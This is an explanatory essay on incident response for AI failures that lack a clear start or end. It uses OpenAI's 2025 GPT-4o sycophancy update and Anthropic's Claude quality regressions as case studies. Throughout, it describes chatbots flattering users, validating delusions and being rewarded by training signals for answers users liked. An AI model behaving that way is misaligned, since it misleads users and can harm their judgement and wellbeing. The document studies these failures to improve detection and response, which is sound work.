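# Incident response for AI failures with no clear start or end

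## What an incident lifecycle assumes

Incident response is the work an organisation does when something goes wrong with its computer systems. Organisations plan this work in advance, usually around an incident lifecycle, which divides it into phases, typically preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. The lifecycle comes from cybersecurity, where the usual problem is an intruder. Security teams and lawyers now recommend it for AI systems as well.

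Some AI failures don't fit such a plan well. A model can become slightly more flattering with each of several updates. Its answers can get worse for a minority of users one week and a different minority the next. A person can come to harm over months of conversation with a chatbot, even though no single exchange would alarm a reader. In cases like these, a responder filling in the incident form gets stuck on fields as basic as the start and end dates.

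### The phases, and one intrusion run through them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Its second revision, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), sets out four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The phases form a loop, because what a team learns from one incident goes into its preparation for the next. Phases can also repeat within an incident, since responders cleaning malware off one machine often discover a second infected machine and go back to detection.

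Many practitioners count six steps. *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (2017), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, lists them as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. The difference from NIST's phases matters little, since the six-step version renames detection as identification and splits the third phase into three steps.

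A hypothetical but ordinary case illustrates the steps. On a Monday, a payroll clerk types her password into a fake login page. Her employer prepared for such attacks long ago. It keeps clean copies of its software and records of normal network traffic, and everyone knows who may shut down a server. On Tuesday night, the thief logs in as the clerk and tries the same password on other systems. A log records repeated failed logins from an unfamiliar machine, and an alert wakes the analyst on call. She confirms that the clerk is at home asleep, declares an incident and determines its scope, which is one account and two servers.

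Next, the analyst disables the account and takes both servers off the network (containment). Her colleagues then delete the remote-access program that the thief left (eradication), rebuild the servers from clean copies, issue the clerk a new password and increase logging for a few weeks (recovery). Cichonski and colleagues recommend holding the review meeting within several days of the end of the incident. Their first question for the meeting is exactly what happened, and at what times, which this team can answer to the minute.

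### Five assumptions

The response went smoothly because the intrusion had five properties: a start, an observable sign, a boundary, a known-good state (an earlier version or configuration that people trust and can restore) and an end. Cichonski and colleagues give instructions that depend on all five, but never list them as assumptions.

A chatbot, by contrast, can slowly become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose its maker ships ten updates in a year and, before each one, measures how often the model endorses a user's mistaken claim. The maker blocks any update that raises this rate by more than two percentage points over the previous version. Each update raises it by 1.5 points, so all ten pass, and by December the rate is 15 points higher than it was in January. This is a gradual failure,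 one that grows in steps too small to notice individually.

The 2012 guide recommends measuring the time from the beginning of an incident to its discovery, and writing a formal chronology. Here the first update is a candidate for the beginning, but it was harmless by the maker's own rule. The seventh update is another, because it took the total past ten points, but nobody had chosen ten as the threshold, and a different threshold would give a different start date.

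The observable sign has a similar weakness. Responders recognise trouble by comparing what they see with a baseline, the level against which they judge later readings. Cichonski and colleagues advise them to learn normal behaviour by reviewing logs often. That works against a thief, whose logins look unlike the clerk's. With the chatbot, however, each release resets the baseline, and an analyst who reads transcripts every week gets used to the tone. Comparing December with January would show the fifteen-point difference at once, but the maker's rule doesn't require that comparison.

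To establish an incident's boundary, the guide has responders identify every affected machine so that they can repair it. The chatbot's failure in one sense reaches every user, because they all receive the same model, but nothing distinguishes the few who come to real harm. The maker can't isolate the failure as responders would by taking two servers off the network. It can only switch the service off for everyone or leave it on.

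For a model, restoring a known-good state means rolling back to an earlier version. Version nine is nearly as flattering as version ten, so going back one step achieves little. Going back to January's version discards a year of other repairs, and that version also endorsed some mistakes. There is no fixed point for declaring the incident over, either. The 2012 checklist tells responders to confirm that the affected systems are functioning normally, which is straightforward for a rebuilt server. For flattery, somebody has to choose the level that counts as normal, and if nobody has chosen it beforehand, they will choose it under pressure to close the case.

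### What the 2025 revision changed

NIST (2025) announced on 3 April 2025 that a third revision had superseded the 2012 guide. Its authors, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain why they dropped the old cycle. When NIST drew it, they write, incidents were relatively rare, most had a narrow and well-defined scope, and responders usually finished within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. (The contrast is a little too neat. Cichonski and colleagues had already warned in 2012 that recovery from a large incident may take months.)

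The new model uses the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern (strategy and policy), Identify (knowledge of the organisation's risks) and Protect (safeguards) go on all the time. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response. Lessons from all six can feed into Improvement, a category within Identify, at any time.

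| 2012 phase | Six-step version | 2025 Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Identification | Detect, with Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment, eradication, recovery | Respond and Recover, with Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Improvement |

Of the five assumptions, the revision most relaxes the one about an incident's end. Nelson and colleagues say that a team should often share lessons as soon as it identifies them, rather than waiting until the incident is closed. The revision also somewhat relaxes the assumption about an incident's boundary. They expect broad and changing incidents, call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the job, and warn that a superficial search can leave an incident running indefinitely on other targets. That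 warning still assumes that the incident has a boundary, which a better search would find.

The other three assumptions are almost unchanged. Responders must still reconstruct the sequence of events and find a root cause. They still declare an incident when adverse events meet criteria that the organisation has defined, and although monitoring now extends to any deviation from expected activity, that still requires knowing what activity to expect. Recovery still means restoring from clean backups, whose integrity the team checks first. One entry in the tables mentions establishing "post-incident operational norms", which might leave room for a new normal, but its recommendations cover restoring services in the right order and confirming the return to normal operations. Even the end remains as a formal step, in which somebody uses criteria to declare recovery over and writes an after-action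 report.

The 2025 model helps the maker of the flattering chatbot a little. An employee who notices in March that the chatbot's tone is shifting can report it without opening an incident, but she still has no rule for deciding when the shift has gone far enough to act on.

Both revisions also define "incident" in a way that can exclude AI failures such as growing flattery. The 2012 definition is a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies, acceptable-use policies or standard security practices. The 2025 definition, taken from a US statute, covers anything that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law and of much the same policies. A company has lawful authority to update its own model, so growing flattery would count as an incident only if it broke a law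 or a policy, and the company may have no policy on flattery. This omission is understandable in documents about security, but an organisation that copies their definitions into an AI response plan will have the same gap.

### Hidden, diffuse and cumulative failures

Onset poses two separate problems, and security teams routinely deal with one of them, an incident whose beginning they did not see. Cichonski and colleagues recommend keeping old logs because a team may discover an incident days, weeks or even months late. The SANS Institute's *SCORE Security Checklist* applies the six steps to advanced persistent threats, well-funded groups that settle quietly into a network to steal its data. Under the checklist, responders run recorded network traffic through their detection tools again once they know what to look for, and they take full images of disks and memory because some intruders never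 write to disk. With enough of this evidence, a team can often trace the intrusion back to the first compromised machine.

Such an intrusion has a hidden start, a real starting point that only later investigation finds. With perfect records, an investigator could name the minute of entry. The ten-update chatbot has no start in that sense, because even perfect records would show only ten small increases and no date when the incident began. The lifecycle can accommodate the intrusion's hidden start, but it provides no way to handle the chatbot's missing date.

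Users report only that the system seems different from before, which may not show whether a single software change is responsible. Behavioural drift is the neutral term for a change over time in how a deployed AI system responds, whatever the cause. It differs from what IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, calls model decay. In model decay, the model may answer exactly as it always did while the world changes and its training data becomes outdated, as happened to models trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. The cause of decay therefore won't appear in the release history.

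Whether investigators can find an incident's hidden start depends on what records the organisation kept. Microsoft's security team points out that, to protect users' privacy, AI systems often log little, keep records briefly and remove identities, which leaves investigators with less evidence. They may therefore never find a start that complete records would have revealed.

Failures also differ in how their damage is spread. The password thief did concentrated damage, to one account and two servers. A diffuse failure is spread thinly over many users or requests, so that no single case looks serious. If one conversation in ten thousand goes badly and a service handles ten million a day, a thousand go badly every day, and a reviewer who reads a random hundred will almost certainly see none of them. Such a failure also rates low on the usual severity scales. Cichonski and colleagues rate functional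 impact from "none" to "high" according to whether the organisation can still provide its services, and to whom. A chatbot that still answers everybody, but slightly worse than before, would score "none" or at most "low".

The last distinction is whether repairing the system also repairs the harm. When a server crashes and the team restarts it, users have lost an afternoon. Cumulative harm builds up over many exposures, none of which would cause it alone, and a rollback only stops it from growing. If months of flattery from a chatbot have damaged someone's judgement or marriage, the damage remains after the company withdraws the faulty version. Data leaks are a partial precedent from security. The 2012 guide has a category called "not recoverable", with sensitive data posted in public as its example, and it suggests passing part of such a case to a more strategic team that works on preventing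 the next breach and alerting the people whose data leaked. That approach also makes sense for cumulative harm, up to a point. But a leak happens at a specific moment and leaves a list of victims, while a company whose chatbot has harmed people slowly may have no such list.

### The case for keeping the lifecycle

Microsoft's team still thinks most of the fundamentals of incident response apply to AI: one person is clearly in command, responders stop the harm before they finish investigating it, staff can raise an alarm early without fear of blame, and the organisation tells people plainly what it knows and what it only suspects. But teams need new categories of harm, because dangerous instructions or content aimed at a particular group do not fit the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a plan lacks the right category, responders will file these harms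 under "other". Teams also need to watch for new signals, such as odd patterns in a model's output, spikes in user reports, shifts in the confidence scores of content classifiers and unexpected behaviour after an update.

Microsoft's team also changes how a response ends, dividing repair into three stages. Responders block the known bad inputs within the first hour, widen the search and the blocks over the next day, and then correct the classifiers or the model itself, however long that takes. A watch period follows each stage because the same prompt can produce different answers on different days, so one passed test is weak evidence that a fix works. The team accepts that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect. The IAPP article takes a similar approach, mapping AI failures onto the six steps and adding two preconditions, an inventory of the organisation's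 AI systems and a baseline for how each one normally performs.

The case for an incident lifecycle is persuasive when a chatbot suddenly begins giving out dangerous instructions, but much less so when it gradually becomes more flattering. A blocklist of bad inputs doesn't help, because flattery can follow any input. User reports may not spike, because users who enjoy the flattery have no reason to complain. The watch period comes closest to what a gradual failure requires, but only if the team never ends it and always compares the readings with the same fixed baseline. That makes it permanent monitoring rather than a stage in the lifecycle.

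Critics of event-based rules would add that some harm is an ongoing condition across a population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. IT departments also already have a separate process, problem management, for causes that outlast the incidents they produce. Neither point refutes Microsoft's first principle. The IAPP article lists questions that any employee should be able to answer on the day of a failure, including who can decide to pause or stop operations. The maker of the flattering chatbot needs an answer to that question whichever process it adopts, because all ten of its updates passed the test and someone will have to override the results.

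## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users as the hypothetical chatbot in the previous section did. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The incident was fairly easy to handle because the update had a date, users complained at once and OpenAI still had the earlier version. The months before and after the update are much harder to fit into an incident report.

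### Five days in April

The dates come from OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff then spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model's behaviour was not what they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that free users were already back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day.

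| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Ran its pre-launch checks and kept the previous version | Preparation |
| 24–25 April | Released the update | None (the incident begins) |
| 25–27 April | Monitored usage and complaints | Detection and analysis |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt | Containment |
| 28–29 April | Restored the previous version | Eradication and recovery |
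| Late April and 2 May | Published two explanations | Post-incident activity |

The phases fit this incident closely. OpenAI also acted in the order that Microsoft's team recommends, stopping the harm before it had finished investigating. It could do so because rolling back an update doesn't require knowing what went wrong. On 2 May, three days after removing the faulty version, the company was still working out the cause. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's explanation of this personality bug to a good outage postmortem.

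Two facts made this possible. The release date pointed to the update as the likely cause, so nobody had to search months of transcripts to find when the problem began. The previous version was also ready to deploy across the service, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two explanations.

### How several harmless changes added up

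OpenAI makes a new version of GPT-4o by post-training a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It trains the model on examples of good responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might reward correct answers, and another might reward answers that users like. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

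The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory (what the chatbot retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

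Two changes can each pass their own test but together push training towards flattery, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. Now suppose another team proposes a second new signal with the same scores and weight as the thumbs signal. Tested without the first, it gives the same result. If OpenAI adopts both, the primary signal's share falls to three fifths and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64.

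Small changes added up here as they did in the example of the ten-update chatbot, but in a single release. Users noticed the changes because they all arrived on one Friday, and might not have noticed them if they had been spread over a year.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". It adds that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account gives the weights, so outsiders can't check how much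 of the shift the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused.

Both fit OpenAI's admission in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer, so it can't show what a month of such answers did to their judgement.

### Why the checks before launch failed

OpenAI checked the model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Internal experts talked to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then ran safety evaluations and, finally, an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everybody else's.

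None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, a category that leaves out people whom a chatbot flatters into bad decisions. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of its deployment process.

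The A/B test, OpenAI's most realistic check, favored the sycophantic version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Any test that counts approval and return visits will tend to score flattery as an improvement.

The remaining check was the vibe check, or hands-on testing. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts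 are hard to reconcile, unless the discussion never entered the formal test results. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI already had the correct diagnosis and lacked only a measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable metrics. Either way, OpenAI overruled the testers and launched the update, a decision it has since called wrong.

OpenAI should have had a measure of sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged the behaviour. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained to Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted. OpenAI lacked a routine way to find out that the update went against its policy on flattery.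 Because that policy already existed, the gap in the security definitions of "incident" was not the problem here.

### The emails in March

One of the first signs had come in March, a month before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people amazed by their conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that the chatbot understood them better than any human did, and they believed it was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman passed the emails to several senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

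OpenAI's awareness of the problem did not lead to anything like its response in April. The people who sent the emails were delighted and weren't demanding a fix. No new release stood out as the cause, and OpenAI had no threshold at which strange emails would trigger a response. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

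A second warning came the same month. OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during marathon sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The doubt was reasonable, since such an average can't show whether heavy use led to worse outcomes or the other way around. But a break reminder takes little effort to add, and OpenAI eventually added one.

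For the rollback team, the failure began on 24 or 25 April. It may instead have begun with an earlier update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 27 March, which the company described as making GPT-4o feel more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". The newspaper doesn't say when the emails arrived, however, and any that came before 27 March must have concerned an older version. The notes date the previous GPT-4o update to 29 January, and that entry mentions a model that is "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji.

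OpenAI could not have determined from its own published record when the rise in sycophancy began. In August 2024 it told users that it would like to say exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. Without sycophancy scores for the earlier updates, nobody can say which of them started the rise, or whether it had a start at all. The April update is best seen as a sudden jump on top of a gradual failure, and OpenAI treated only the jump as an incident.

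### Was the restored version known to be good?

The rollback returned users to the late March version, which staff called GG. Altman posted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. There was a hint of this even in The Decoder's coverage of HH's release, which quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promising a fix.

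Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose not to use older versions because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The maker of the ten-update chatbot faced the same dilemma. OpenAI's public wording was careful. It promised "more balanced" responses from the restored version but never claimed that this version was free of sycophancy.

Users also did not get GG exactly as it had been in March. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that succeeded GPT-4o, reports that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in production. It adds that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's responses less than post-training does. The adjustment was probably sensible, but it suggests that OpenAI did not fully trust GG as it was.

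No published scores exist for HH and GG on the same test, which a fair comparison would require. This is partly because HH launched only in ChatGPT and not through the API, the interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model (Neowin, 2025). Researchers usually run automated tests through the API, and HH was gone before they had much chance to test it another way.

In August 2025 OpenAI published sycophancy figures for the most recent GPT-4o, which was presumably the restored version, GG, or something close to it. The release notes record no new GPT-4o model between the April rollback and August, only a change to its instructions about image generation. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69 per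 cent less prevalent with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75 per cent less prevalent for paid users.

If so, the version that OpenAI restored was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward signal, so a similar test may somewhat understate the new model's sycophancy. The online figures are also only relative. OpenAI did not publish the starting level, so a fall of 69 per cent could be from a high level or a low one.

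An independent audit supports this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to play a user sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking, in 20-turn conversations based on 14 opening prompts. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and the reinforcement of delusions, each weighted by strength. GPT-5 still averaged almost one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The ratio is rough because the sample was small (56 conversations) and the human graders agreed only moderately.

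The audit also casts doubt on whether systems with the same version name behave the same way. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, even though OpenAI presents the two as equivalent. The GPT-5 endpoint produced about ten times more bad behaviour than good in mid-August, but more good than bad by early October, under the same name. A team that wants a known-good state for a chatbot therefore has to preserve the model along with its prompt, filters and routing, and test them together.

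Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison. In March 2025 the company said it planned to offer that month's improvements as a dated model in the API, which would have given researchers a fixed copy. It never did so, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, and it removed the undated model on 17 February 2026. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o still available is from November 2024. On the available evidence, users and OpenAI judged GG to be less sycophantic than HH, but no published measure showed that GG was good.

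### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, so replacing GPT-4o contained the sycophancy more thoroughly than the April rollback had, but only briefly. Some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By 8 August, Altman was already addressing GPT-4o's return, according to a TechCrunch headline that Kirgis and colleagues cite. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers that month. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

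OpenAI then announced a narrower measure on 2 September, a router that could pass sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional. In principle this is an attractive way to contain a diffuse failure, since it affects only the conversations most likely to go wrong. But it depends on a classifier recognising those conversations, and it can switch a user who chose GPT-4o for its manner to a different model when she is most upset.

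OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o for good. It gave notice on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it within customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them would find the loss frustrating.

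Wu's study of the Keep4o movement, a campaign by users who wanted the model back, shows how strongly some of them felt. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the campaign's hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked after the August removal and reached a higher peak around the February retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31 per cent cited its style and the quality of its responses (a post could count under two reasons). Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2 per cent were mainly about finding an alternative.

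These figures describe committed campaigners, who posted almost ten times each on average, so they can't show how common this attachment was among GPT-4o's users. Wu also used a language model to classify the posts. Still, the figures show that a fix can take away something users value, which the lifecycle doesn't account for. When a security team takes a server offline, the team and the server's users both want a clean server as soon as possible. But many of the campaigners wanted the warmth that OpenAI was trying to reduce. Some were probably right that it did them good, and the people it harmed might well have objected to losing it too.

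The distress is an argument for notice and a gradual transition. OpenAI gave users neither when it abruptly removed the model in August, and gave them 15 days' notice when it retired the model in February. The distress is a weaker argument for restoring the old model, because anyone who became more attached during the extra six months would find the second loss harder. OpenAI also had its own reasons to accommodate the complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

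In its retirement notice, OpenAI wrote that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a model can be kind while telling someone that a business plan is bad. But the two are closely related, and OpenAI was still adjusting warmth in its newer models, so the retirement of GPT-4o is a poor closing date for the failure.

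### The promise to block launches

In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch, even if it had only proxy measurements or testers' impressions as evidence and the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH should have been enough to stop its launch. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

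OpenAI kept its commitment on measurement, at least at first. The GPT-5 system card has a section on sycophancy, and in October 2025 OpenAI added evaluations of emotional reliance. A rollback in June 2025 also suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to act on its monitoring. It withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after release because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. This didn't require a public outcry, but the tools caught the problem only after users had the model, and it was a kind of problem OpenAI already had a detector for.

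The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass an alignment evaluation before even its own staff could use it, which is earlier than the promise required. But alignment covers far more than flattery, and a model could pass that evaluation with a tone that many people would find cloying. In May, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) for a model that people use for everyday conversation. The card's contents page lists safety tests with simulated mental-health conversations but has no heading for sycophancy, although the simulations may cover some of the same behaviour.

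OpenAI discloses more in its release notes than it did in 2024. It announced changes to its models' tone in January, February, March and May 2026, and in August it clarified in the Model Spec how a model should handle a user's false premises. But the entries on tone are brief and list no known limitations. In the 16 March entry, OpenAI said it had reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which had evidently already reached users. OpenAI also changed how long a reasoning model thinks before answering on 10 January, but the change appears only in an entry dated 4 February, which also says that OpenAI corrected a mistake it had made in the process.

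The promise would be hard to keep in a repeat of April 2025, when the evaluation results and A/B test looked good but a few experienced testers thought something was off. OpenAI's system cards describe only models it released, so they can't show how often testers' concerns have blocked a release since then.

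## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

Users complained for weeks in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Both times Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes, each with a specific date. Unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, which grew slowly, these failures had definite but hidden starts, so the ordinary incident response lifecycle should in principle work for them. Anthropic still took six weeks from the first change to publish an explanation in 2025, and seven weeks in 2026.

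### August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic runs the models on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and customers reach them directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

The routing error came first. Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Claude Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to them by mistake.

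Those percentages understate how many people the fault affected. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing unusual.

The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

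The history of the compiler bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs and put in a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which in some configurations returned completely wrong results. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

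The defect therefore existed before it caused harm. The date the harm began is also slightly uncertain, because Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August for the deployment.

### March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes changes to Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the models or the API.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Claude reasons in text before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much it reasons. At high effort, some users waited so long that the screen appeared frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but they soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the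 setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. On 26 March Anthropic shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, a stored copy that makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits so fast.

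Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, a model that tended to be wordy. The instruction was to use at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps at which Claude runs a command or edits a file) and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3 per cent drop on one test with the limit in place.

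| Fault | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus models); 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | Erratic answers to the same prompt |
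| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent work |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits running out |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Poorer code |

### Why separate faults looked like a general decline

Anthropic had several overlapping changes to suspect, each affecting different people, whereas OpenAI had only one recent release to suspect when it rolled back GPT-4o. Programmers who never left a session idle for an hour did not encounter the deletion bug, and those who had set the effort level by hand did not notice the new default. Users' combined reports described a product that was worse for some people, in different ways, on some days.

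Unrelated changes added to the confusion. On 26 March 2026, the day the deletion bug shipped, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster during weekday peak hours. It expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Earlier in March it had also changed how long Claude Code kept some cached text. The deletion bug, the peak-hour limits and the caching change were all possible reasons for a subscriber to run out of allowance on 27 March.

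Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems users described in either year. In 2025 the company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Anthropic says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude makes a syntax error and then corrects it, a test that scores only the finished program will pass the run, but a user watching the screen sees the error and pays for the correction. In 2026 two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

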